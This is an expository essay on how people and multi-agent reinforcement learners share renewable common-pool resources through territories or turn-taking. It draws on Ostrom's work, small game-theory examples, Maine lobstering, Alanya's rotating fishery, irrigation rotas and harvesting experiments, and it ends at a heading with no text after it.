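# Taking turns or dividing territory: how people and learning agents share a renewable resource

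## The problem of sharing a resource that regrows

It is difficult to keep people out of fisheries, pastures and irrigation canals, and whatever one user takes is gone for the others. Economists call such a resource a common-pool resource, and describe it as renewable if its stock grows back. Some groups that depend on a renewable common-pool resource ruin it, while others keep it productive for generations. Successful groups have often assigned each user a part of the resource or had users take turns.

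Researchers have studied the choice between dividing territory and taking turns in fishing villages, laboratory games and simulations where computer programs learn by trial and error. In *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game*, Hughes, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had both people and learning programs play Clean Up, a five-player game built at Google DeepMind. Both took turns, although the game also allowed them to divide territory. Evaluating the paper's explanation requires some knowledge of the economics of shared resources, game theory and how such programs learn.

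### Stock, flow and the temptation to take too much

In *Governing the Commons*, the political scientist Elinor Ostrom (1990) distinguishes a resource's stock from its flow. The stock is the resource system, such as a fishing ground or a groundwater basin. The flow is what the system yields for people to take, in units such as tons of fish or cubic metres of water. A renewable resource lasts as long as users, on average, withdraw no more than the stock replaces. The size of the flow depends on the state of the stock, so a heavy catch this year lowers the possible catch next year for everyone. Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) build their model on this dependence in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*.

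Suppose five boats fish one lake, and each fish left in the water this year becomes three by next year, when the five crews split whatever is there equally. A crew that takes a fish now has one fish, but if it leaves the fish, it can expect only three fifths of a fish next year. So each crew takes the fish, and the five together end up with two fewer. Perolat and colleagues give the general condition: users keep harvesting as long as each one's share of the loss to the group is smaller than the gain from one more unit. A single crew cannot prevent this by holding back, because the other four will take much of what it leaves.

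This is the "tragedy of the commons", which *The Drama of the Commons* (Dietz, Dolšak and colleagues, 2002) treats as a central concept in the study of the environment. It tends to happen but is not inevitable. In *The Nature of Common-Pool Resource Problems* (1990), Gardner, Ostrom and Walker use the term "commons dilemma" only when users' current strategies leave them worse off than they could be and a better set of coordinated strategies is feasible. So a lake with more fish than anyone wants to catch is a common-pool resource but does not pose a dilemma.

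### Dividing a harvest and dividing work

The lake example concerns only what people take, but some shared resources also need upkeep. A canal, for example, silts up, and somebody has to dig it out. A farmer who skips the digging gets the same water afterwards as the neighbours who did it, so each farmer has an incentive to skip it. Ostrom therefore distinguishes appropriation, which is taking units from the flow, from provision, which is building, repairing and maintaining the stock.

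The strategic structure of provision can differ from that of the lake example. Gardner and colleagues quote a case from the political theorist Michael Taylor, in which two neighbouring cultivators depend on the same dikes and ditches. Either could do all the work, and each would rather the other did it, but a flood would be so disastrous that either would do the work alone if the other refused. Game theorists call this the game of chicken. The cultivators still have to settle who does the work, and a rota is an obvious way to do that.

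Writers distinguish appropriation from provision in different ways. Ostrom classes limiting the harvest to protect the stock as provision, because it concerns the future of the resource, while Perolat and colleagues class it as appropriation. Their usage is more convenient for comparing territories with turns, since it sorts cases by what the users have to divide. Under this usage, an *appropriation problem* is how to limit and allocate what people take, and a *provision problem* is how to get them to do the work that keeps the resource productive. The two are linked in practice, since Ostrom points out that users who think the harvest is shared unfairly may refuse to help with the upkeep.

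Both problems can be solved by dividing up either space or time. In a *territorial solution*, each user keeps to a separate part of the space, for example by fishing one bay or clearing one stretch of canal. In *turn-taking*, users share the same place or task in rotation.

### Two fishers and two spots

The smallest interesting case has two fishers, A and B, and two fishing spots. The numbers come from Kaivanto (2018), *Community-level natural resource management institutions*, and we treat them as a day's catch. A boat fishing alone catches 8 at the good spot or 6 at the poor one. Two boats at the same spot split its yield. Each cell gives A's catch, then B's.

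| | B at the good spot | B at the poor spot |
|---|---|---|
| **A at the good spot** | 4 and 4 | 8 and 6 |
| **A at the poor spot** | 6 and 8 | 3 and 3 |

An *equilibrium* is a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing strategy alone. When A fishes at the good spot and B at the poor one, neither gains by moving alone, because A's catch would drop from 8 to 3 and B's from 6 to 4. This is therefore an equilibrium, and so is the reverse arrangement. In a third equilibrium, each fisher picks at random every day, choosing the good spot with probability 5/7. The boats then often end up at the same spot, so each fisher can expect only 5.14 a day, or 10.29 for the pair, compared with 14 when they split up.

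If the two fish every day, they can divide the territory, with A always taking the good spot and B the poor one, or they can alternate, swapping spots every morning. Under either plan, a fisher who departs from the plan on a given day loses 2 or 5 that day and gains nothing later, as long as the other carries on as before. Both plans are therefore equilibria of the repeated game. After ten days, A has 80 and B has 60 under the territorial plan, while each has 70 under alternation. The total is 140 either way, so the plans are equally efficient, but alternation is fairer.

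(Alternation is not quite even if the fishers are impatient. If each counts tomorrow's fish at nine tenths of today's, the one who starts at the good spot averages about 7.05 a day and the other 6.95.)

Kaivanto achieves fairness differently, by assigning the spots with a coin toss, so that each fisher gets 7 on average. This is fair before the toss, but if one toss settles a whole season, someone still spends the season at the poor spot.

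The two follow one plan or the other by *convention*. A convention is one of several possible equilibria, and it lasts because everyone expects it, as with driving on the left. An efficient convention may not appear. Gardner and colleagues, who analysed the general form of this game, thought that under open access the random equilibrium, which includes collisions, was much more likely than either of the orderly ones.

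When the spots differ a lot, the balance between the plans shifts because fixed spots no longer last without enforcement. In another of Kaivanto's examples, the good spot is worth 14 and the poor spot is worth 6 to a boat fishing there alone. If B moves in on A at the good spot, B gets at least half its value, or 7, every day. That is more than B would get at the poor spot, and A can't prevent it with any threat short of force.

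Alternation can survive if both fishers understand that after any intrusion they will crowd the good spot forever. On a day at the poor spot, B could gain 1 fish by intruding, but would then get 7 tomorrow instead of 14. The plan holds if B values a fish tomorrow at least a seventh as much as a fish today, which requires very little patience.

Territories can also be stable, but the owner of the good spot has to keep watch for intruders, which takes effort. If the owner catches an intruder with probability p, and a caught intruder gets nothing, intruding is worth 7 × (1 − p) on average. This is less than the 6 from not intruding once p exceeds one in seven.

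### What territories and turns demand

A territory needs boundaries that users recognise and some means of exclusion, but it can remove the temptation to overharvest. The two-fisher game leaves out this benefit because yesterday's catch has no effect on today's. In the lake example, a crew with a bay to itself, and with fish that stay in the bay, collects all three of next year's fish instead of three fifths of one.

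But the success of dividing territory depends heavily on whether the fish stay put. *All CPRs Are Not Created Equal* (Blomquist, Schlager and Tang, 1991) classifies fisheries as resources with fugitive (mobile) units and no storage, unlike groundwater, which moves relatively little and is stored in its basin. If the fish move between territories, dividing a fishing ground can settle who fishes where without protecting the stock.

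Taking turns does not provide this protection by itself. Any fish a crew spares near the end of its turn are left to the next crew, so it has much the same reason to strip the place as it had before the crews took turns. Rotation works more simply where a single turn can't do lasting damage, or where people take turns doing a chore.

Taking turns requires timing and memory. Two fishers who could not remember the previous day would see the same two spots each morning and could not alternate unless something external marked the days. *Taking Turns in Continuous Time* (Zhao, 2021) tested the value of such a marker in the laboratory. Participants repeatedly played battle of the sexes, a game in which two people want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes. They often alternated when the game ran in separate rounds. In continuous play they had no natural cue for switching, and a signal that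 did not affect payoffs made both coordination and alternation much easier.

The two fishers must also settle who goes first. Lau and Mui (2012) analyse a strategy in which players independently choose roles at random until they happen to choose different ones, then alternate. If each fisher chose a spot by flipping a fair coin every morning, they would take two days on average to end up at separate spots. In the simulations in *How individuals learn to take turns* (2005), players also needed a little randomness to discover alternation and synchronise their turns, but steady alternation required almost deterministic behaviour.

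People may also be tempted to go out of turn. Nobody wants to in the game with payoffs of 8 and 6, but an irrigator whose crop is dying does. Ostrom writes the condition for following a rule as C > B − S, where C is the return from following it, B the return from breaking it, and S the sanction on someone who is caught. In a drought, B can be the entire harvest. Each farmer can promise to wait as long as the others wait, but the promise is hard to rely on if people can steal water unseen.

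### Programs that learn by trial and error

A two-by-two table can't represent how real users move around, see only part of what is going on and learn from experience what works. Researchers who simulate such users work with a *Markov game*. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel, 2026) traces this model to a 1953 definition by the mathematician Lloyd Shapley. One step of the game runs as follows.

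1. The world is in some state s. For the fishers, s would hold the positions of both boats and the number of fish at each spot.
2. Each player i receives an observation oᵢ, which in most of these simulations is partial, such as the patch of water around the player's own boat.
3. Each player chooses an action aᵢ, and all act at once.
4. The world moves to a new state s′ with probability T(s′ | s, a₁, …, a_N), which depends on everyone's actions together.
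5. Each player receives a reward rᵢ, for instance one point per fish.

A *policy* is a rule that gives player i's probability πᵢ(a | oᵢ) of taking each action a when it observes oᵢ. Learning means adjusting the policy to increase the expected sum of future rewards, where a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ for some discount factor γ just below 1. Hughes and colleagues used γ = 0.99, so a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37 per cent as much as an immediate one. A policy that depends only on the present observation has the same limitation as the fishers without memory. To take turns, a player needs either some record of the past or a visible cue.

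Multi-agent reinforcement learning means several programs learning in this way at once. In the *independent* form that Hughes and colleagues describe, each program has its own neural network and its own stream of experience, and shares nothing with the others. To each learner, the others are part of the surroundings.

An agent's surroundings change as the other agents learn. Maisonhaute and colleagues illustrate this with rock-paper-scissors, where paper is the right answer to an opponent who always plays rock, but only until the opponent learns. Garrido-Merchán (2026) states in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process* that an independent learner faces an ordinary single-player problem if the others have frozen their policies, but not if they are learning too. Guarantees that hold for one learner alone therefore do not carry over to a group.

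A learner also has to try actions that do not currently look best, and it usually does this by acting partly at random. In *epsilon-greedy* choice, the program estimates the total reward that will follow each action. With probability 1 − ε it takes the action with the highest estimate, and with probability ε it picks uniformly at random from all the actions. With eight actions and ε = 0.1, it takes the action with the highest estimate 91.25 per cent of the time and each of the others 1.25 per cent. Perolat and colleagues trained their agents this way.

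Other algorithms draw every action from the policy's own probabilities, and one action's probability can get close to 1 too early. To counter this, the programmer adds an *entropy bonus* to the learning objective. The bonus is a small multiple of the policy's entropy, −Σ π(a) log π(a), which is large when the probabilities are spread out and zero when one action has probability 1. For two actions, the entropy is 0.69 when the probabilities are 50/50 and 0.33 when they are 90/10. The learner then becomes less random only where doing so earns enough reward to make up for the lost bonus.

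### Why learners can miss an equilibrium

If early accidents lead two epsilon-greedy learners (ε = 0.1) in the original fishing game to favour different spots, A the good one and B the poor one, each then strays from its favourite on one day in twenty. B catches 4.2 on average when it tries the good spot, since A is nearly always there, and 5.85 when it stays at the poor spot. B therefore learns that the poor spot is the better choice for it, while A learns that the good spot is better for A. Both stray on the same day about once in 400 days. B does well on those days, but A catches 6 instead of its usual 8, which gives it no reason to swap again. The territories last because the learners happened to settle into them first. If the learners had memory and had fallen into alternation instead, one-day experiments would have discouraged them from leaving it in the same way.

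Proofs that learning converges do not remove the difficulty. Shcherbinin, Redina and colleagues (2026), in *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry*, note that a common family of methods converges once it is near a stable equilibrium, which leaves open which equilibrium that will be.

Learning agents also don't always settle on the better outcome. In a stag hunt, two hunters can cooperate to catch a stag worth 4 to each or hunt hares worth 3, and a hunter who goes after the stag alone fails. Garrido-Merchán reports that noisy independent learners end up hunting hares. Early on, each hunter acts partly at random, so hares are the safer choice for the other. By the time both are reliable enough to cooperate, neither is trying for the stag.

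Some equilibria take learners a very long time to reach. In *Loss aversion fosters coordination among independent reinforcement learners* (2019), plain independent learners could always learn to take turns in one version of a two-player game, given a long enough horizon and slow enough learning, but they needed more than 100,000 episodes, while people needed about 25.

Another weakness of epsilon-greedy choice and the entropy bonus is that both add randomness to one action at a time. With the eight actions and ε = 0.1 from before, a learner has about a one in 10¹⁹ chance of taking ten particular actions in a row if none of them is the one it currently rates highest. If an arrangement brings rewards only after several learners have all kept to an unusual pattern of movement for a long time, they may never experience it.

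## Fishing grounds and irrigation canals

Territories work best where the catch stays in one place, as lobsters mostly do. Irrigation water flows, and farmers who share a canal often take turns instead. Fishers at Alanya, on the Turkish coast, combined territories with turns by giving each boat its own spot for one day at a time.

### Lobster territories in Maine

A mature lobster ranges over only about 32 km in a year, according to *Evidence of cultural group selection in territorial lobstering in Maine* (Waring and Acheson, 2017). Fishers catch lobsters in traps on the sea floor, each marked by a floating buoy. Anyone with a state licence may legally set traps, but in practice a newcomer must also be accepted by the local *harbor gang*, the crews of roughly 8 to 50 boats, mostly from one port, who treat a stretch of water as their own.

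These territories usually cover less than 100 square miles. A square of that size is about 16 km across, so a lobster can walk out of it within a year. Still, a gang can hope to catch many of the lobsters it spares later on, a larger proportion than the crews sharing a lake in the earlier example could expect of their fish.

Fishing territories are either nucleated or perimeter-defended. In nucleated territories, the usual kind on the mainland, fishers' sense of ownership is strong near the port and weakens with distance. In perimeter-defended territories, found mostly around islands, fishers know the boundary to the yard and defend everything inside it.

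Gangs warn intruders verbally and damage their traps or cut the trap lines. Trap cutting is illegal and the victims often retaliate, so a defender risks lost gear, prosecution and injury for a benefit that goes to the whole gang. As with digging out a canal, each member would rather leave the work to someone else. A small group within the gang usually does it. Older men with high prestige often leave the risky part to younger ones and still get better access to the preferred spots. At least two island gangs hold frequent formal meetings where they decide, among other things, who will drive off intruders.

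A strict boundary is harder to maintain. The gangs that maintain one are smaller, more isolated and harder to join, and some admit only people whose family owns land on the island. Nucleated territories are easier to invade. Around 1960, fishers from upper Muscongus Bay began setting traps at the mouth of the bay, where crews from two other ports fished. After years of trap cutting, the outer bay became a mixed fishing area.

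Little is known about how the system began. Before 1900, fishers worked close inshore from small boats without engines, generally next to land they or their families owned. As lobstering grew, individuals could no longer defend these patches alone, and neighbours began to defend them together. In the 1920s, engines let boats travel further and brought neighbouring gangs into conflict.

Waring and Acheson argue that territorial practices then spread from gang to gang by imitation, but they have no direct evidence. They infer this mostly by elimination, because fishers rarely move between gangs and gangs rarely split or die out, which leaves copying as the main route. They accept that gangs could also have invented similar customs independently. The clearest case of copying involves later territories set in law. Swan's Island in 1984 and Monhegan in 1998 won state protection that barred outside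 boats from their waters. Fishers on Isle au Haut saw the benefits and asked the legislature for the same protection in 2002, without success.

A gang that keeps outsiders away still has the lake problem among its own members. From the 1950s, fishers in most gangs set more and more traps to keep up with one another, which meant fewer lobsters per trap, more work and more tangled gear. In the 1970s, four island gangs that already defended their perimeters capped the number of traps per fisher. Defending the perimeter first makes sense, since there is little point in sparing lobsters for outsiders to catch. A later limit of 475 traps at Swan's Island cut costs and raised incomes. Most other gangs got limits only after a 1995 law divided the coast into seven zones with elected councils.

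### Turns on an irrigation canal

A farmer can't fence off a share of the water in a canal, because water that passes one gate is available at the next. According to *The Role of Information in Governing the Commons* (Janssen, 2013), many farmer-run irrigation systems give each farmer a set time to draw water, based on the farm's size and position along the canal.

Suppose three farms of 2, 1 and 3 hectares share a canal, and each gets the full flow for two hours per hectare. The first farmer has the water from 6 to 10 in the morning, the second from 10 to noon, and the third from noon to 6. If the first farmer keeps the gate open until 11, the first farm gets a quarter more water and the second loses half of its share. The second farmer therefore has a strong reason to be at the gate at 10.

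Ostrom explains why farmers can keep up a rotation without paying many guards. The farmer whose turn is ending would like to run over, and the next would like to start early, but each is there to stop the other. Monitoring takes no extra effort because both are already at the canal to use their water.

The rule is also easy to check. Janssen points out that a person in the wrong place at the wrong time is plainly breaking a rule about where and when to harvest, even if nobody has seen them take anything. The three farmers need only a clock to check whose turn it is, but if they divided the flow by volume, each would have to know how much water was passing through the other two gates.

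This works best at the handover. If someone upstream opens a gate in the middle of another farmer's turn, that farmer may notice the flow drop but has to walk up the canal to find out why.

### Alanya's moving boats

At Alanya the seabed drops so steeply that only a narrow strip near the shore is suitable for nets. In the 1950s, eight to ten fishermen worked there, and whoever reached a spot first could fish it. Conflicts grew as the number of fishermen increased in the 1960s. Late in that decade, the fishermen began to develop, by trial and error, the system that Berkes (1992) describes in a chapter of *Making the Commons Work*.

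Each September, the fishermen list the licensed participants and the named fishing spots. The spots are far enough apart that a net at one does not block the fish heading for the next. The crews meet in a coffeehouse and draw lots for their starting spots, and every boat then moves one spot east each day. The fishermen sign the list and leave copies with the mayor and the rural police.

The system runs from September to May and covers bonito and other migratory fish, which move from east to west until January and then return. Berkes mentions only the boats' eastward shift. Ostrom and *Alanya Coastal Fishery*, an SES Library case summary last updated in 2025, report that the boats also reverse direction in January.

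To see how the rotation works in a small case, suppose four boats share three fishing spots worth 4, 6 and 14 a day, so one boat stays ashore each day.

| Day | West spot (4) | Middle spot (6) | East spot (14) | Ashore (0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C | D |
| 2 | D | A | B | C |
| 3 | C | D | A | B |
| 4 | B | C | D | A |

After four days, every boat has caught 24. If the boats had kept their first positions, A would have caught 16, B 24, C 56 and D nothing. The total is 96 either way.

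In 1983 there were 34 spots and 37 boats, so over a full cycle each boat got 2 days at prime spots, 5 at the next best, 27 at ordinary ones and 3 days off, when the crew could mend nets or fish with longlines in deeper water. Kaivanto notes that catches are equal only if the spots keep their relative value through the season and the crews are equally skilled and hardworking.

Intruders were easy to notice because the spots were close together and boats fished them every day. Kaivanto suggests that the rotation also held because a boat that takes a better spot wrongs a different crew each day, whereas under a fixed allocation it would wrong the same crew all season. If C's crew refuses to leave the east spot in the table, it wrongs B on day 2, A on day 3 and D on day 4, and in a small port it may need help from any of them in an emergency.

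In the earlier two-boat example with spots worth 14 and 6, a boat gains only one fish every second day by intruding, so it has no reason to intrude if the goodwill it would lose is worth more than half a fish a day.

Kaivanto assumes this loss of goodwill without measuring it, but Berkes's account is consistent with it. Violators faced social pressure in the coffeehouse and sometimes threats of violence. As far as Berkes knew, the organisers never removed anyone from the list, and they admitted privately that they had no authority to do so.

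They had no authority to turn away licensed fishermen either, which became a serious problem. The number of boats rose from 37 in the 1983–84 season to 60 in 1988–89, while the number of spots rose only from 34 to 37. Each boat could now use a spot on 37 days out of 60, down from 34 out of 37. Some of the growth came from fishermen who entered extra boats to get more draws, which pushed others to do the same, much as Maine lobstermen had matched one another's traps. The group barred anyone without fishing gear from the draw, but this didn't solve the problem.

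Rotation limited the number of nets, since a boat without a spot had to wait, but Berkes lacked the data to show that the catch was sustainable. In summer the fishermen sought snapper and other fish that do not migrate, and they saw no need to rotate. By 1985, eight boats had echo-sounders that could find the rocky outcrops where snapper live. Many others soon got them, and by 1987 the snapper were depleted. These fish stayed in place, as lobsters do, but nobody had created territories to protect them. According to Kaivanto, tourism had completely displaced fishing at Alanya by 2005.

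### Villagers vote on the rules

*Dynamics of Rules and Resources*, by Cardenas, Janssen and Bousquet, reports on three games about shared resources, played in 2007 by 72 groups of five villagers in three Colombian and three Thai villages. Each group played ten rounds, voted on a rule, and played ten more rounds from a fresh start. The players could not talk, and they learned only the group's totals, not individual amounts.

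The forest game started with 100 trees. Each player could cut up to five per round, or fewer once the stock fell below 25, and one tree grew back for every ten left standing. Cutting as fast as possible would exhaust the forest in five rounds and give the group 115 trees. With the best plan, which holds back for the first five rounds, the group would get 165. The groups chose among three rules:

- **Lottery:** two players, drawn at random each round, may cut.
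- **Rotation:** two players may cut each round, on a fixed schedule.
- **Property:** every player may cut up to two trees each round.

A die roll decided whether an inspector came, with a one-in-six chance. Anyone caught breaking the rule had to return the trees and give up three more.

*Breaking the elected rules in a field experiment on forestry resources* (Janssen, Bousquet and colleagues, 2013) reports results for the 24 village groups and for eight groups of students who played the following year. The table shows how many groups chose each rule, how often players broke it, and the average number of trees standing before and after the vote.

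| Participants | Rotation | Lottery | Property | Rule breaking | Trees before | Trees after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colombia, fishing village | 3 | 1 | 0 | 83% | 41.0 | 46.1 |
| Colombia, forest village | 3 | 1 | 0 | 80% | 38.3 | 55.1 |
| Colombia, irrigation village | 4 | 0 | 0 | 70% | 29.4 | 43.3 |
| Colombia, students | 2 | 0 | 2 | 49% | 24.5 | 40.9 |
| Thailand, fishing village | 3 | 1 | 0 | 65% | 36.7 | 55.5 |
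| Thailand, forest village | 3 | 0 | 1 | 43% | 35.2 | 61.0 |
| Thailand, irrigation village | 3 | 1 | 0 | 48% | 36.0 | 60.2 |
| Thailand, students | 0 | 1 | 3 | 44% | 39.6 | 40.6 |

Nineteen of the 24 village groups chose rotation, while five of the eight student groups chose "property", which gave each player a quota of trees. This is evidence that villagers like taking turns, but it doesn't show that they prefer turns to territories, because no rule gave anyone a separate patch of forest.

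The rules did slow the cutting. Across all 32 groups, the average number of trees left at the end rose from 4 to 17. In the village groups with rotation, the average player's harvest fell from 3.43 to 2.94 trees a round in rounds when the stock was at 25 or above. Full compliance would have lowered it to 2, so the harvest fell by about a third as much as the rules required.

Earnings also fell, from 125 to 113 per group after penalties. But a group that followed the rule perfectly would have earned only 100 over the ten rounds, less than the 115 from stripping the forest at once without a rule. The game ended too soon for the trees left standing to be worth anything to the players, so the drop in earnings is weak evidence of how rotation would do over a longer period.

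The high rate of cheating is not surprising either. A player who cut five trees out of turn gained 5 and faced a one-in-six chance of losing 8, an expected loss of about 1.3. Cheating would have been unprofitable only if the chance of inspection were more than five in eight. On a canal or at Alanya, the person whose turn it is will almost certainly notice someone cheating. The experiment hid individual choices, so it tested rotation without the monitoring that makes it easy to enforce.

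The villagers' attitude to outside rules probably also mattered. In the village groups with rotation, Colombians who trusted their neighbours more broke the rule more often, while more trusting villagers in Thailand followed it more often. When the researchers returned a year later, they learned that many Colombian villagers had seen the rules as an outsider's, even though they had voted for them. Janssen and colleagues suggest that players who trusted the others could count on them not to object to rule-breaking.

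#### When turns discourage upkeep

The irrigation game in *Field experiments on irrigation dilemmas* (Janssen, Bousquet and colleagues, 2012) added a provision problem. Each of five players received 10 tokens a round and decided how many to put into maintaining the canal. The total determined the water supply, and the players then drew water one after another, starting upstream. If everyone put in 5 tokens, the canal supplied 40 units of water. The first player could take all of it and finish with 45, leaving the others with only the 5 tokens each had kept.

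Groups again chose rotation most often, which here meant that players took turns drawing water first. This reduced the group's performance. Players contributed more when they were due to draw first, and then took most of the water. A lottery for the order, held only after everyone had contributed, did not have this effect, because nobody knew when it was worth contributing less. Across all the rules, Cardenas and colleagues found that villagers' average earnings fell by about 12 per cent, while downstream players got a much better share.

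In the fishing game, five players chose between two sites and decided how hard to fish. Five or more units of effort at one site depleted its stock, which recovered only after two rounds with almost no fishing. The rotation rule closed each site for two rounds at a time so that it could recover, but this sent all five players to the other site, where one unit of effort each was enough to deplete the stock. Cardenas and colleagues found no significant change in fishing effort after the votes, whichever rules the groups had chosen.

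### When a boundary is worth defending

Waring and Acheson apply a rule from ecology to Maine: an area is worth defending if its owners gain more from it than they lose by defending it. Ownership is worth less when the resource moves around or varies widely with the seasons. In *Should I stay or should I go?*, Freeman, Anderies and colleagues (2019) modelled two groups of foragers and two habitats whose food supplies peak at opposite times of year. When seasonal swings are severe, the land can feed more people if the foragers move between habitats, but when swings are mild, it can feed more if each group stays in its own.

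The model includes a penalty for moving. As the population nears the limit of what the land can feed, a failure in one habitat can spread to the other as foragers move between them. Freeman and colleagues think this pressure could lead groups to close their boundaries. They illustrate the two patterns with Kalahari foragers, who visit and share one another's waterholes, and the Modoc of California, who treated trespass as a cause for war. These examples do not test the model, and foragers who move with the seasons are not strictly taking turns, because nobody assigns them a time.

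Unequal spots favour rotation, but only if fishers can move their gear. Kaivanto compares Alanya with the cod fishery of Newfoundland and the eel fishery of Languedoc in France, where traps stayed in one place all season. Fishers there drew lots for fixed places and had two each. In Languedoc, whoever chose first in the first round chose last in the second. With four fishers and eight places worth from 8 down to 1, the first fisher would get 8 and 1, the second 7 and 2, the third 6 and 3, and the fourth 5 and 4, so each would have a total of 9.

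The two systems also differ in how people detect intruders. A farmer waiting for water needs to watch one gate at one time, while the owner of a territory has to worry about the whole area all season. Buoys make this somewhat easier for Maine's gangs, who can use them to find an intruder's traps after the intruder has gone home.

How hard it is to keep others out also depends on the law, as Berkes's other Turkish cases show. At Çamlık lagoon, a cooperative leased the fishery from the state, which gave it the legal right to exclude outsiders. Its members patrolled the boundary, though some trespassers got away. Berkes judged this the only stable fishery among the three successful ones he revisited.

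At Taşucu, small-boat fishermen drove illegal trawlers out of their bay with shotguns in 1970 and controlled the area for more than a decade. Starting in 1983, shrimp trawlers obtained permits to enter. The cooperative's catch fell from 34.3 tons that year to 22.8 tons in 1987, and some members left the bay to fish in deep water towards Cyprus. In the Bay of Izmir, more than 750 licensed boats competed with many part-time fishermen. No group could defend a fishing area, and many fishermen had trouble defending even their own nets.

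## Harvesting experiments in which people could talk

The villagers in Colombia and Thailand chose among rules that researchers had written, and the villagers could not discuss those rules. Marco Janssen, Elinor Ostrom and others also developed a laboratory game in which students could make their own rules. Students who could talk often divided the field among themselves, or agreed to wait together while the resource grew.

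### The token game

Janssen (2010), in *Lab Experiments for the Study of Social-Ecological Systems*, describes a version he ran with Ostrom and two others. Five players see the same field of 29 by 29 squares on their screens, with tokens on 210 of them. Each player moves a dot with the arrow keys and presses the space bar to pick up the token beneath it. Each token is worth two cents. A period lasts four minutes, and the screen shows the time left.

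Every second, each empty square grows a new token with probability p × n/8, where p is 0.01 and n is the number of tokens on the eight surrounding squares. With three neighbouring tokens, the chance is 0.01 × 3/8, or 0.375 per cent. The figures in the last column of the table hold if the neighbouring tokens stay where they are.

| Neighbouring tokens | Chance of a new token each second | Chance within four minutes |
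|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1% | 91% |
| 3 | 0.375% | 59% |
| 1 | 0.125% | 26% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

The field's growth rate depends on how full it is. If tokens fill a share d of the squares at random, the average empty square has about 8d neighbouring tokens, so the field gains roughly 841 × (1 − d) × 0.01 × d tokens a second. It gains about 1.6 tokens a second when it is a quarter full, 2.1 when it is half full and only 0.4 when it is 5 per cent full.

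The best plan is therefore to let the field fill to about half, harvest no faster than it regrows, and clear it just before time runs out. Janssen estimates that a group could collect 665 tokens this way. Players who grab everything at once get only a few more than the original 210.

### Waiting together

In the 2010 experiment, 165 people in 33 groups each played six periods. In three periods, players could neither communicate nor punish one another. In the other three, depending on the group, they could exchange text messages before harvesting, pay one token to take two from another player, or do both.

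Groups that started without chat or punishment emptied the field in about 90 seconds, and even faster in the next two periods. By Janssen's statistical estimates, a group collected about 290 tokens in its first period without chat or punishment, about 410 in its first period with chat, and about 440 in its third period with chat.

Players used the chat to discuss when and where to harvest. They often agreed that everyone would leave the field alone for a set time. By the rough formula above, an untouched field would grow from 210 tokens to about 320 in the first minute.

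Players who wait together divide time by all stopping and starting at the same moments. This differs from turn-taking because nobody ever has the field alone. A rule to wait is easier to agree on because it is the same for everyone, whereas five players who want territories have to settle who gets which part, and five who want turns have to settle who goes first. The rule is also easy to check, since anyone who picks up a token too early has broken it.

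Janssen does not describe players harvesting in rotation, and they had little reason to in this game. Without chat, the five players took about 290 tokens in 90 seconds, or roughly two thirds of a token each per second. Even at twice that speed, players harvesting one at a time would collect only about 310 tokens in four minutes, less than half the optimum. Rotation makes more sense at a fishing spot with room for one boat. Still, these players could all see a reliable clock and used it to stop and start together, so a shared time signal is not enough to make people take turns.

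A group could agree to wait in very few words. In one version of the experiment, reported in *The effect of constrained communication and limited information in governing a common resource* (Janssen, Tyson and Lee, 2014), some groups could chat only during the four-minute harvesting periods, so typing took time away from harvesting. One group sent just 14 messages and raised its average harvest from 325 tokens in the three periods without chat to 524 in the three with it. The first message, four seconds into the period, was "WAIT!!!!!!!" Players also asked everyone to stop, to share and to take only tokens that had others around them. In the next period, one player proposed taking everything in the last 30 seconds. No one used the chat to assign places.

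It is less clear how long such agreements last once people stop talking. In the 2010 experiment, groups that could both chat and punish in the first three periods collected significantly less in the next three, when they could do neither. The drop occurred in groups that had used punishment. Groups that could only chat showed no significant drop. But in 2014, Janssen and colleagues combined results from 44 groups, 22 of them from an earlier experiment, and found that harvests fell significantly after the chat ended.

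Punishment without chat did not raise harvests in the 2010 experiment. Janssen suggests that a player who lost two tokens could not tell whether the punishment was for speed, place or the amount taken. Punished players slowed down if the group could chat, but without chat they behaved no differently from anyone else.

### Paying for a private plot

An earlier version of the game gave some players territories without letting them talk. Janssen, Goldstone and colleagues (2008), in *Effect of rule choice in dynamic interactive spatial commons*, recruited 165 students in 33 groups of five, separate from the groups in the 2010 study. The students harvested tokens worth one cent each from a field of 20 by 50 squares, which started half full. In the first round, anyone could harvest anywhere. On average, the groups emptied the field in 82 seconds and collected 180 tokens per person, while careful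 harvesting would have yielded about 540.

Before the second round, players in 20 of the groups could each pay 50 tokens towards dividing the field into five private plots. Everyone in a group got a plot if at least three of the five players paid; otherwise, the field stayed open and those who had paid lost their 50 tokens. Of the 100 players, 46 paid, and nine of the 20 groups got plots. The researchers imposed plots on nine other groups and left the field open for the last four, without letting them choose. The table shows the results of the second round, which lasted 330 seconds.

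| Second round | Groups | Tokens per person | Seconds until the last token was gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players chose plots | 9 | 278 | 290 |
| Researchers imposed plots | 9 | 289 | 319 |
| Players voted, but too few paid | 11 | 178 | 86 |

Plots raised the average harvest by about 100 tokens, twice what each payer had spent. Chosen and imposed plots did not differ significantly, so the gain seems to have come from having a territory rather than from choosing one.

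Most people who paid said they wanted control of their own plot or better results for themselves, and only 20 per cent mentioned the group. Of those who did not pay, half saw no benefit in plots and 30 per cent hoped that enough others would pay. Setting up territories can also be a provision problem, because everyone in the group gets a plot whether or not they helped pay for it.

Players could still steal from one another's plots. For each stolen token, the computer had a 10 per cent chance of catching the thief, who lost 5 tokens the first time they were caught, 10 the second and 15 after that. On average, a stolen token was therefore worth half a token to a player who had never been caught, nothing to one who had been caught once, and minus half a token to one who had been caught twice or more.

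Although stealing was profitable at first, players stole an average of only about 16 tokens each, and 30 per cent never stole any. Thieves rarely went more than a few squares over the border. Players stole more when their neighbours' plots were fuller than their own, but not when others had stolen more from them.

In the third round, the researchers opened the whole field again. Groups that had chosen plots collected 1,002 tokens on average, up from 892 in the first round but well below the 1,390 they had collected with plots. Players who had paid for plots kept harvesting fairly slowly, and those who had refused to pay took advantage of this and ended up with more.

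The harvests of the 15 groups that never had plots did not improve significantly over the three rounds. This is some evidence that people who can't talk to each other do not easily discover territories by playing, although Janssen and colleagues did not report whether these players kept to separate areas. The players also had much less practice in three rounds than trained agents had before they began defending territory in a similar game.

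### Dividing the field by agreement

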